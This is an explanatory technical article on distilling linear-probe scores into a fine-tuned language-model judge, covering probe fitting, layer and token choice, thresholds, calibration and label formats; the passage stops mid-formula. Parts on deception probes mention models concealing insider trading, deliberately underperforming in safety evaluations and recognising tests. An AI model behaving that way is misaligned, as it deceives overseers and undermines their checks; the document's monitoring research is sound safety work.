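# Training a language-model judge on the output of a linear probe

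## Probes, judges and the reasons for turning one into the other

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and scores some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether a reply is a lie. The probe works only with access to that internal state, so developers who want the same verdict from the text alone can use the probe to label a large body of text, then fine-tune a second language model on those labels. The second model becomes a judge, which is a language model that takes in a text and returns a verdict or a score.

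### What a linear probe computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each activation contains 8,192 numbers, so a message of 100 tokens produces 8,000 activations. A probe normally uses activations from a single layer, either from one token or pooled over many.

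From an activation $h$ the probe computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $w \cdot h$ is the sum of the products, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy activation with three numbers, $h = (1, 0.5, -1)$, with weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -2$. The products are 2, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. Adding $b$ gives −1, and $\sigma(-1)$ is about 0.27.

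Logistic regression finds $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples, with $y = 1$ where the property is present and $y = 0$ where it is absent. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives a standard form of the quantity to minimise:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

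A positive example that scores 0.27 adds about 1.3 to the sum, and one that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1. The last term penalises large weights. Without a penalty like this, a probe with thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples can easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

The idea goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which examined image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once, and insisted that the measurement leave the network unchanged. They also pointed out that fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

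### Judges and distillation

A prompted judge is an ordinary language model given written instructions but no further training. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built several to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. They gave each model the conversation and two possible continuations, one calling it high-stakes and one low-stakes, and converted the likelihoods of the two into a probability. They tried four prompt templates and kept the best for each model, because the wording could change the result a lot, especially for small models.

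A fine-tuned judge has had its weights adjusted on labelled examples of the task. McKenzie and colleagues built one by replacing the layer that produces words with a classification layer and training the whole model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues kept the model's vocabulary and trained the model to complete a fixed question with "harmful" or "not".

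Distillation is the training of one model to reproduce the outputs of another. The name and the standard recipe come from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, though they credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. Their concern was size: a large network, or a committee of networks, was too expensive to serve to many users, so they trained a small network (the student) to match its output probabilities. Those probabilities carry more than the winning answer does. A picture of a BMW may have a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but the chance of its passing for a carrot is far smaller, and a student that learns both numbers learns something about how the teacher generalises. To make small probabilities count, Hinton and colleagues divided the teacher's raw outputs $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before normalising them:

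$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher $T$ spreads the probability more evenly. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way without regularisation made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs. They also noted that the examples used for the transfer can be entirely unlabelled, and converting a probe into a judge depends on this.

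When a probe's scores are used to train a judge, the teacher is effectively the subject model (the model whose activations the probe reads) up to the probed layer, plus the probe. The probe itself has only a few thousand parameters, while the student may have billions, but the probe needs the subject model's activations to compute a score. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) uses probe predictions as training targets in this way for multiple-choice questions. The student never receives the teacher's internal states, so it can have any architecture.

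### The procedure in five steps

1. Collect seed labels: a small set of texts, each marked for whether it has the property.
2. Run the subject model over those texts, record its activations and fit a probe to them.
3. Run the subject model over a much larger body of unlabelled text and let the probe score every item.
4. Convert the scores into training labels, either hard labels (yes or no) or soft labels (a probability).
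5. Fine-tune the student on the texts and their labels. From then on it needs neither the probe nor the subject model.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) followed a similar sequence in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. Their seed set held up to 500 pairs of chatbot replies, each marked to show which reply people preferred. A linear probe then scored the replies in up to 50,000 unmarked pairs. They labelled the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred and used these labels for fine-tuning. As far as they know, nobody had used probes to spread labels at this scale before. Their pipeline produces a chatbot with adjusted preferences rather than a judge, so their results bear more directly on steps 1 to 4 than on step 5.

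How small the seed set can be depends on the property. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that very few positives may be enough to train a useful probe for a rare property, where negatives are plentiful. However, one of the test tasks was spam detection, which the paper describes as a simple concept for modern language models, and it does not claim that the result holds for subtler concepts.

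### Three measures of a detector

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

The false positive rate is the share of negatives that a detector wrongly flags at a given threshold, so 10 flags among 1,000 harmless messages is a rate of 1%. A high AUROC can hide poor performance at the low false positive rates that matter in practice. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on their test sets, but at a false positive rate of 1% their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. In a stream of 100,000 messages with 100 real positives, those rates would give 43 correct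 flags and 999 false ones. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues report a variant of AUROC that concentrates on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, instead of plain AUROC.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated detector gives 100 texts a score of 0.8, about 80 of them should be positive. Calibration is independent of ranking, so halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the probabilities badly wrong. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly scored too low compared with the reference labels, and that the error differed between datasets. Miscalibration matters for the student because it learns from labels, not from a ranking. A probe that ranks texts well can still produce poor hard labels if the cut-off is in the wrong place, and poor soft labels if it gives 0.3 where the probability should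 be 0.6.

### What conversion buys, and what it costs

The simplest reason to train a judge on a probe's output is that people often have only text. Company logs, public datasets and the replies of commercial models behind an interface all come without activations, and few operators would store them. At two bytes per number, one Llama-3.3-70B activation takes up 16 kilobytes, while its token takes up a few bytes. A student judge can run on any of this text, whichever model or person wrote it.

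That advantage is limited, because anyone who has the subject model's weights can feed it stored text, including text that another model wrote, and read off fresh activations, as in Step 3. Conversion is therefore necessary only when the person running the detector does not have the subject model, for instance because its developer will share a judge but not the weights. Otherwise, the choice depends on cost and convenience.

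Whether a probe or a judge needs less computation depends on whether the subject model is running anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a simple averaging probe on Llama-3.3-70B takes 8,192 arithmetic operations per token, while a judge based on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B takes 16 billion, about two million times as many. They assume that the 70B model is already answering the user, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation. Without that assumption, each token takes 140 billion operations. The probe reads layer 31 of 80, so the computation could stop there, but that would still take roughly 54 billion operations per token, more than three times as many as the 8B judge. A probe therefore adds almost no computation to live monitoring of the subject model, while the student is an additional model to run. The student needs less computation than the probe for an archive, once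 the labelling and fine-tuning are done.

The extra cost depends on the size of the judge. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes misuse detection at Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say that monitoring all traffic with a language model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost. Cunningham and colleagues use overhead figures of 0.6% to 25% for separate classifiers of various sizes and 0.1% for a probe, though they call the probe figure illustrative because the model's architecture is confidential. Small judges can run in parallel with the main model, so they need not delay its reply.

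Developers can also use both in a cascade, where the probe scores everything and passes only the uncertain cases to a judge. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of queries to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error rate than with either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar gain and attributed it to the two stages making different mistakes. A judge trained on the probe's labels may be a poor choice for the second stage, since it has probably learned many of the probe's mistakes.

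Another advantage of a student is that it starts out as a language model and may still follow written instructions after training. To exempt fiction from a rule about violence, for example, the operator of a probe has to collect new examples and refit it, while the operator of a student might only need to add a sentence to the prompt. This may not work, because fine-tuning on one fixed question does little to keep the model responsive to changes in that question, and a student with a bare classification layer can no longer answer in words.

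Josh Engels, a research scientist on DeepMind's interpretability team writing in his own name, thinks people should usually classify with a language model rather than a probe. He gives four reasons that can favour a probe. The first is efficiency, when the probe reads the model that is already generating the text. The second is safety, because a model's own answers may not be trustworthy about matters such as deception or whether it has recognised that it is being tested, and a reading of its internals might help. Engels cites *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), in which the probe's direction is the difference between average activations in test settings and in deployment settings. The third is elicitation, when the model has the knowledge but nobody can find a prompt that draws it out in the desired form, and labelled examples convey what is wanted better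 than a description does. The fourth is calibration, because a probe may estimate the model's confidence better than the model does when prompted. The evidence on calibration is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues found most of their prompted and fine-tuned judges poorly calibrated, but their probes were not reliably well calibrated either.

Of these four, efficiency is lost in the conversion, because the student needs its own pass over every text. The other three concern the quality of the probe's scores and could justify training on its labels. Elicitation seems the most likely to do so, because 300 examples can define a concept for the probe, which can then label 50,000 texts to teach the student that concept. The safety case is harder to make, because the student has to detect from the text alone what the probe detected from activations.

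### The same parts in reverse order

Much of the literature on probes and judges describes the opposite procedure, in which a language model labels the data and a probe learns from those labels. McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write and label about 8,000 short texts, then trained their probes on them. Cunningham and colleagues used roughly 70,000 prompts that Anthropic's Claude models had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Both groups wanted a monitor that takes little compute to run.

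Results from one procedure may not apply to the other. If a probe does well after training on GPT-4o's labels, that shows that activations can carry GPT-4o's distinctions, but it is weak evidence about whether a judge can learn a probe's distinctions from text. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned only GPT-4o's reading of "high-stakes", although they also report substantial agreement between its labels and those of human annotators.

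The two procedures can also form a loop. If a language model supplies the seed labels in step 1, the probe learns that model's judgement, and the student learns it second-hand from the probe's labels on the corpus. It would be simpler to have the language model label the corpus directly. Using a probe makes sense when the seed labels contain information a prompted judge could not have supplied, such as the verdicts of domain experts or a record of what a model went on to do, or when labelling the whole corpus with a strong judge would cost too much.

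## From activations to training labels

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes to detect deliberate deception by Llama-3.3-70B. They tried two sets of seed examples. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained replies to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets, but they still considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence against deception.

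To get labels from such a probe, a developer has to choose the seed examples, the layer and tokens to read, the fitting method, and the rule that turns a score into a label.

### Building the seed examples

What a probe measures depends heavily on its seed examples, because logistic regression will use any difference that separates the two groups. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how the contrasting instructions deal with this. The experimenter inserts a plain fact, such as one about the blue whale, as the model's reply in two copies of a conversation. The opening instructions tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in one copy and a deceptive one in the other. The reply is identical in both copies, so any difference between its activations must come from the instructions. The experimenter also leaves out the last five tokens of the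 reply, so that the probe can't rely on whether the finished statement is true.

In the role-playing data, by contrast, the honest and deceptive answers have different content. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), which reused the data as a test set, describes 371 scenarios. Each gives a character a reason to lie, asks a relevant question and supplies an honest and a deceptive answer. A probe trained on these answers can therefore pick up on the content of a lie as well as the circumstances in which the model tells it.

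The wording of the instructions can matter more than any other choice. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on the options compared. The Gemma probes covered only three layers and were trained on short factual statements, so the layer and the tokens had less room to affect performance than they would across a whole model or on long conversations.

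For other properties, a pair may need two different texts. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. They had it write pairs of situations first, then messages for each pair that were as similar as possible in length and style. They discarded messages that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes or was unsure about, and those with the most telltale words. Even so, a classifier that only counted words could sort the training data with 88.9% accuracy, using words like "crisis" for high stakes and "minor" for low stakes. On the external test sets, a word-based classifier did far worse than the probe, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

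Negatives need to be chosen as carefully as positives. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, a reply is positive when it agrees with a user's false claim. If all the negatives were disagreements, a probe could succeed by detecting agreement of any kind, so 29% of the negatives are replies that agree with a true claim. They acknowledge that they did not measure how well their probes separate the two kinds of agreement, so their AUROCs may still partly reflect detection of agreement in general.

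### Which layer to read

Developers usually choose the layer by cross-validation. They split the seed examples into five parts, fit a probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. They do this at every layer and keep the layer with the best average score. Both halves of a pair should go into the same part, or the probe will be tested on near-copies of its training examples.

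Bajwa and Poesio did this for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes messages. They suggest that more complex properties take more layers to form. For deception, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so cross-validation gave little reason to prefer one of these layers over another. Bajwa and Poesio report that, in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read layer 22 for deception and McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 for high stakes.

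A layer that works on the seed examples may not be the best for the corpus. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared two layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, about 20% and 66% of the way through the model. On a test in which the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, the AUROC of logistic regression was 0.76 at the shallower layer and 0.84 at the deeper one. On another, in which the model gives wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, it fell from 0.64 at the shallower layer to 0.31 at the deeper one. An AUROC of 0.31 means that the probe usually ranks honest answers above lies, so labels based on it would tend to be reversed. Detecting this problem requires labelled examples from the corpus, because cross-validation on the seed examples can't reveal it.

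A probe can also read several layers at once. Galatolo and Beloucif used the three layers around or just after the middle of the model. Brown and Russell concatenated the activations from all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, which gave 100,352 numbers per text. Using every layer removes the need to choose one, but it gives a linear probe many more weights to fit. With a seed set of 500 examples, the probe has about 200 weights per example, compared with about 7 for a single layer, so the penalty term matters more.

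### Which tokens to read

A probe gives a score for each token, and the label belongs to the whole text. If $a_1, \dots, a_S$ are the activations of the $S$ tokens in a text, the three simplest ways to get a single raw score $z$ are

$$z_{\text{last}} = w \cdot a_S + b, \qquad z_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (w \cdot a_s + b), \qquad z_{\text{max}} = \max_s\,(w \cdot a_s + b)$$

Suppose a linear probe gives five tokens raw scores of −2, −1, 4, −1 and −2. The last score is −2, the mean is −0.4 and the maximum is 4. The sigmoid turns these into 0.12, 0.40 and 0.98, so the text's label could be clearly negative, uncertain or clearly positive, depending on which score developers use. Because the probe is linear, averaging the raw scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so developers who use the mean need to store only one vector per text. This doesn't hold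 if they apply the sigmoid to each token's score before averaging.

Whether to use the mean, last-token or maximum score depends on where the evidence is in the text. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, and McKenzie and colleagues found that using only the last token consistently did poorly. Bajwa and Poesio got a similar result on real chat conversations, with an AUROC of 0.774 for the mean and about 0.69 for the last token. On the sycophancy dataset, however, the last token worked best. The replies there follow a template and differ mainly in the final word or two, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference. The maximum suits cases where a short passage determines the label, such as one harmful request in a very long prompt, and Kramár and colleagues based some of their probes on it for this reason. But it makes the label depend on the single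 highest-scoring token, even if that score is a mistake.

Some probes learn how much weight to give each token. McKenzie and colleagues' best design, the attention probe, uses one set of weights to determine how much each token counts and another to score the tokens. It did slightly better than the plain mean, but worse on small training sets.

Some tokens should be excluded whichever rule is used to combine activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' contrasting instructions state the label, so a probe that read them could separate the classes without learning anything else. Bajwa and Poesio removed formatting tokens from their high-stakes examples because these made up 53% of the tokens and were identical in both classes. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the last token, the mean and the maximum worked about equally well for preferences, as long as the mean covered only the reply. When the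 mean included the prompt, the preferred and rejected replies became indistinguishable, because both follow the same prompt and its identical activations outweigh the difference between them.

### Logistic regression or a difference of means

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' main probe used logistic regression. A simpler method takes the average activation of the positives, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average activation of the negatives, $\mu^-$:

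$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Using the difference of means as the probe's weights requires no training and no penalty term, but it doesn't account for how the numbers in an activation vary together. Suppose the first number is a signal (+1 for positives, −1 for negatives) plus noise that changes from text to text, and the second number is the same noise alone. The noise averages to zero in both groups, so the difference of means is (2, 0), and every score still contains the noise. Logistic regression can find weights in the direction (1, −1), which subtract the noise and leave the signal.

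In tests on unfamiliar data, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression with averaged scores did best for deception and high stakes. For high stakes it reached 0.774, compared with 0.737 for the difference of means. The difference of means did best for sycophancy, reaching 0.879 when applied to the last token. They had picked the layers using the difference of means, which if anything favoured that method. Their best result on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-playing data was only 0.706, although the original probe had scored 0.964. They think this is probably because their model was smaller, but they did not test a larger one.

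Logistic regression also suits labelling because its scores convert directly into probabilities. The difference of means produces raw scores with no natural zero point, so a developer needs labelled examples to set the threshold for a positive label.

### Fitting a probe without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) fit a probe without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. For each question they write two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and record the model's activation for each. They then subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and do the same for "no", because otherwise the probe could detect which word came at the end.

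The probe assigns each statement a probability of being true, $p_i^+$ for the "yes" version of question $i$ and $p_i^-$ for the "no" version. Training minimises the sum of two loss terms, averaged over $n$ questions:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big( \underbrace{\big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p_i^+,\, p_i^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}} \Big)$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is zero when at least one of them is zero. Each can be satisfied by a useless probe if the other is missing:

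| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the probe averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. In the third row that gives 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

However, a probe that gets every answer backwards can have the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues scored the probe's answers against the test labels both as given and reversed, and reported the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to choose between the two that in principle needs no labels, but anyone labelling a corpus could more simply check a few answers by hand. Even with the higher score reported, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels.

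CCS also assumes that truth is the most prominent difference left after the averages are subtracted. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites earlier evidence that another feature can be more prominent, and the loss doesn't show when this happens. A few hundred reliable labels are therefore probably a better starting point when people can supply them. CCS is more attractive for questions that people can't answer reliably.

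Brown and Russell adapted CCS to multiple-choice questions. Their consistency term is $(\sum_c p_c - 1)^2$, where $p_c$ is the probability that option $c$ is correct. It is smallest when the probabilities add up to 1. Their confidence term is the average of $p_c(1 - p_c)$, which is small when each probability is close to 0 or 1. With four options, giving each a probability of 0.25 minimizes the first term but not the second.

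### Turning a score into a label

**Hard labels.** The simplest rule is to label every text that scores above a threshold positive and every other text negative. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of chat replies unrelated to deception would score above it. At that setting, their probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive replies. Choosing a threshold this way requires no deceptive examples, only ordinary chat, which is easy to find. But the 1% rate applies only to ordinary chat. In a corpus full of situations that tempt a model to deceive, honest replies may score higher, and much more than 1% of them could be wrongly labeled deceptive.

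Slightly tightening an already strict threshold can make a probe miss many more positives. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, researchers replayed the transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations. Their probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but lowering the false positive rate on neutral turns from 2% to 1% reduced the share of positives it caught from 56.8% to 18.9%. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 is no safer. Moustafa and colleagues' logistic probe, which used that cut-off, caught anywhere from none to 99% of the lies, depending on the test set.

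Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of false positives and missed positives on validation data, with the most weight on false positives on harmless text. This requires labelled positives, but it makes explicit how much each kind of error matters. However a developer sets the threshold, the label shows only whether a text's score is above or below it, so a text just above the threshold gets the same label as the most obvious case in the corpus.

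**Soft labels.** A soft label keeps the probe's uncertainty. Brown and Russell put the probe's raw scores through Hinton and colleagues' temperature formula, written compactly as

$$p = \text{softmax}(z/\tau)$$

where $z$ holds one raw score for each possible answer and $\tau$ is the temperature. They used $\tau = 2$. If four options have raw scores of 4, 2, 0 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives 0.85, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 gives 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The order stays the same, but the student gets a clearer indication that the second option was more plausible than the other two. A hard label would have kept only the first option.

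For a yes-or-no property with a single raw score, the formula becomes $\sigma(z/\tau)$. A raw score of 2 gives 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 2. A raw score of zero gives 0.5 at any temperature, so temperature can make a probe's labels more or less confident but can't correct a probe that scores everything too low. That requires adding a constant to the raw scores. Soft labels discard less of the probe's output than the other kinds of label, so they also pass on more of its miscalibration.

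**Ranked labels.** Galatolo and Beloucif's labels record only which of two replies to a prompt scored higher. Such a label needs no threshold, and it stays the same if the probe scores everything too low. It discards the size of the gap and the absolute scores, so a pair scored 0.51 and 0.49 gets the same label as a pair scored 0.95 and 0.05, and the label doesn't show whether both replies are terrible. Labels for close pairs are more likely to be wrong, which label smoothing can allow for by treating every preference as slightly uncertain. A judge trained on ranked pairs learns to give better replies higher scores, but its developer still has to choose a threshold if the judge needs to return a verdict.

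Even a probe that gets many pairs wrong may be near the limit of what the data allow. On the HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences, Galatolo and Beloucif's probes matched the recorded choice about 60% of the time, while human annotators agreed with one another only about 63%. On another dataset, Nectar, the best probes exceeded 75%.

**Filtered labels.** A developer can also keep only the texts with very high or very low probe scores, and either discard the rest or send them to a stronger labeller. Kramár and colleagues' cascade used the same kind of rule, accepting the probe's classification only when the score was below one threshold or above another.

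Filtering removes many of the errors near the boundary, but it also removes the examples the student could use to learn where the boundary is. It doesn't remove the probe's confident mistakes. The right place to centre the filter also depends on how common positives are. In their cascade, McKenzie and colleagues treated the texts nearest the median score as the uncertain ones, since their probes were too poorly calibrated for 0.5 to mark the boundary. The median was a reasonable guess because half the texts in their test sets were positive. In a corpus with 2% positives, the median text is almost certainly an ordinary negative.

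### An example with 10,000 texts

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 texts, of which 200 are positive. At a loose threshold, the probe catches 90% of the positives (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the negatives. That gives 180 correct positive labels and 490 wrong ones. Precision, the share of positive labels that are correct, is 180 out of 670, or 27%. At a stricter threshold, the same probe has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. That gives 120 correct positive labels and about 20 wrong ones, so precision rises to about 86%.

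| Rule | Correct positives | Wrong positives | Correct negatives | Wrong negatives | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 180 | 490 | 9,310 | 20 | 0 |
| Strict threshold | 120 | 20 | 9,780 | 80 | 0 |
| Keep only the extremes | 120 | 20 | 9,310 | 20 | 530 |

The loose threshold produces 510 wrong labels. Labelling every text negative would produce only 200, though it would teach the student nothing. The strict threshold produces about 100, but 80 of these are positives, probably the less obvious ones, that the student will learn to label negative.

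The third row uses both thresholds. Texts above the strict one become positives, texts below the loose one become negatives, and the 530 in between are dropped. Only about 40 of the remaining 9,470 texts have wrong labels, but dropping the middle also removes 60 positives from the training data. If a language model or a person can label those 530 texts instead, the student can still learn from them.

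### What to settle before training the student

Precision depends on the share of positives in the corpus as well as on the probe. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a share of positives $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The loose threshold has a precision of 27% when 2% of texts are positive, 67% when 10% are, and 95% when half are. A threshold with high precision on a balanced test set can therefore produce positive labels that are mostly wrong on a corpus where the property is rare.

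Counting the flagged texts doesn't reveal the share. The loose threshold flags 6.7% of the corpus, more than three times the true figure. If $q$ is the share of texts flagged, the correction is

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

but this is only as good as the estimates of $r$ and $f$. If the developer believed that the false positive rate was 6%, the same calculation would give 0.8%, or 83 positives instead of 200.

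The share of positives also affects calibration. Seed sets often contain equal numbers of positives and negatives, and logistic regression builds that balance into its constant $b$. If the corpus has 2% positives and is otherwise similar, the developer should add $\ln(0.02/0.98)$, about −3.9, to each raw score $z$. A raw score of 2 then means a probability of 0.13 instead of 0.88. Without this correction, the student would learn from soft labels that the property is far more common than it is. Real corpora usually differ from the seed set in other ways too, so it is safer to label some texts from the corpus by hand and find the $a$ and $c$ for which $\sigma(az + c)$ best matches those labels. Hard labels need only a well-placed threshold, and ranked labels need no calibration.

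All of this requires people to check some texts from the corpus by hand. A random sample is inefficient when positives are rare, because 200 random texts would include only about four of them. Sampling separately from different ranges of the probe's score works better. Checking 100 of the texts above the loose threshold would put its precision at roughly 27%, give or take 9 percentage points, enough to show that most of the positive labels are wrong.

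Missed positives are much harder to count. Below the loose threshold there are 20 positives among 9,330 texts, so a sample of 200 would probably contain none. Even then, the rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean 140 missed positives and a recall of only 56%. Checking more texts just below the threshold helps, since missed positives are more likely to be there than at the bottom of the ranking.

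The checkers may also disagree with one another. McKenzie and colleagues checked 20 texts from each of their six test sets. After reducing their ratings to high or low stakes, they agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. On a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, where cultural background often mattered, they agreed with each other only 58% of the time. These figures are rough because the samples were small, but agreement as low as 58% suggests the definition needs revision before anyone adjusts the threshold.

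Reading the probe's mistakes can be as useful as counting them. McKenzie and colleagues wrote difficult prompts by hand, and their probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes. The rating changed to low when they removed the word "emergency". A student could easily learn a mistake like this, because it follows a simple pattern in the text. A developer who finds it in time can add counterexamples to the seed set and refit the probe.

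The developer should settle the labels before fine-tuning the student, because changing them afterward means training the student again. Until then, moving a threshold or recalibrating takes seconds if the developer has saved the raw scores, and refitting a linear probe on saved activations takes little longer. The developer should also keep some of the hand-checked texts out of both calibration and training, because a test against probe labels measures only how well the student copies the probe.

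## Fine-tuning the student on the labels

The student begins as an ordinary language model that predicts the next token. Before training it, a developer has to choose how it will express a verdict. That choice determines how training uses the labels and affects whether the student will still follow written instructions afterwards.

### Three output formats

A classification head replaces the layer that produces words. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) fine-tunes very small models on multiple-choice questions, using a head that is a single vector of weights. The head multiplies the last-layer activation of the final token by these weights and adds up the products to get one raw score. A linear probe does the same calculation but also adds a constant $b$. Qwen3-0.6B's activations hold 1,024 numbers, so the head adds only 1,024 parameters. Developers who fine-tune a student usually train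 the layers beneath the head as well, so the activations can change to suit the task, whereas a probe uses the subject model's activations as they are.

A head can also score every token instead of only the last one. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety model with one head for the user's prompt and another that scores each token of the reply as it appears, so an operator can stop a harmful reply partway through.

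A single-token student keeps its vocabulary. The prompt asks for "1" if the text has the property and "0" if it doesn't. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, calculate the score as

$$p = \frac{P(1)}{P(1) + P(0)}$$

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.24 and "0" a probability of 0.56, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30. *VRLLM* (2026) uses the same format to classify database records written out as text, and computes the loss only on the final 0 or 1. *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* (2025) also restricts the output to the permitted answers during training, so the model doesn't have to learn to avoid all other words. *Koa-decision* (2026) claims that with a single output token, the model needs no separate head and remains an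 ordinary text generator.

A reasoning student writes an analysis and then a score, for example from 0 to 100. The probability of the answer token is no longer a useful score, because the analysis has usually determined the answer by then. Writing the analysis also takes far more computation than producing one token. This format is the hardest to train on probe labels, since a probe gives a number but no reasoning for the student to imitate.

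A head is not clearly more accurate than a written label. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) compared the two on patents using F1, which combines precision and recall. On the dataset with one label per patent, the best model with a head scored 0.860 and the best with written labels scored 0.853. On the dataset where a patent could have several labels, written labels were ahead, by 0.819 to 0.797. Paired tests found no statistically significant difference on either dataset. The models with a head used far fewer trainable parameters, but some of their training runs failed to converge.

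The effect on the student's other abilities may matter more. *CLSGen* (2026) reports that training a model only to classify made its generated text less consistent with its classifications from the start of training. Martin and Roger trained a model on 42,000 single-token examples and found no measurable loss on IFEval, which tests instruction following, or MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning. These results are compatible because neither benchmark measures whether a model's explanation matches its verdict.

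### The loss for hard and soft labels

Whichever of the first two formats the developer chooses, the student produces a probability $p$ that the text has the property. For a hard label $y$, the cross-entropy loss on one text is the expression that logistic regression minimises when it fits the probe, without the penalty term:

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

For a soft label $q$, the probe's probability takes the place of $y$:

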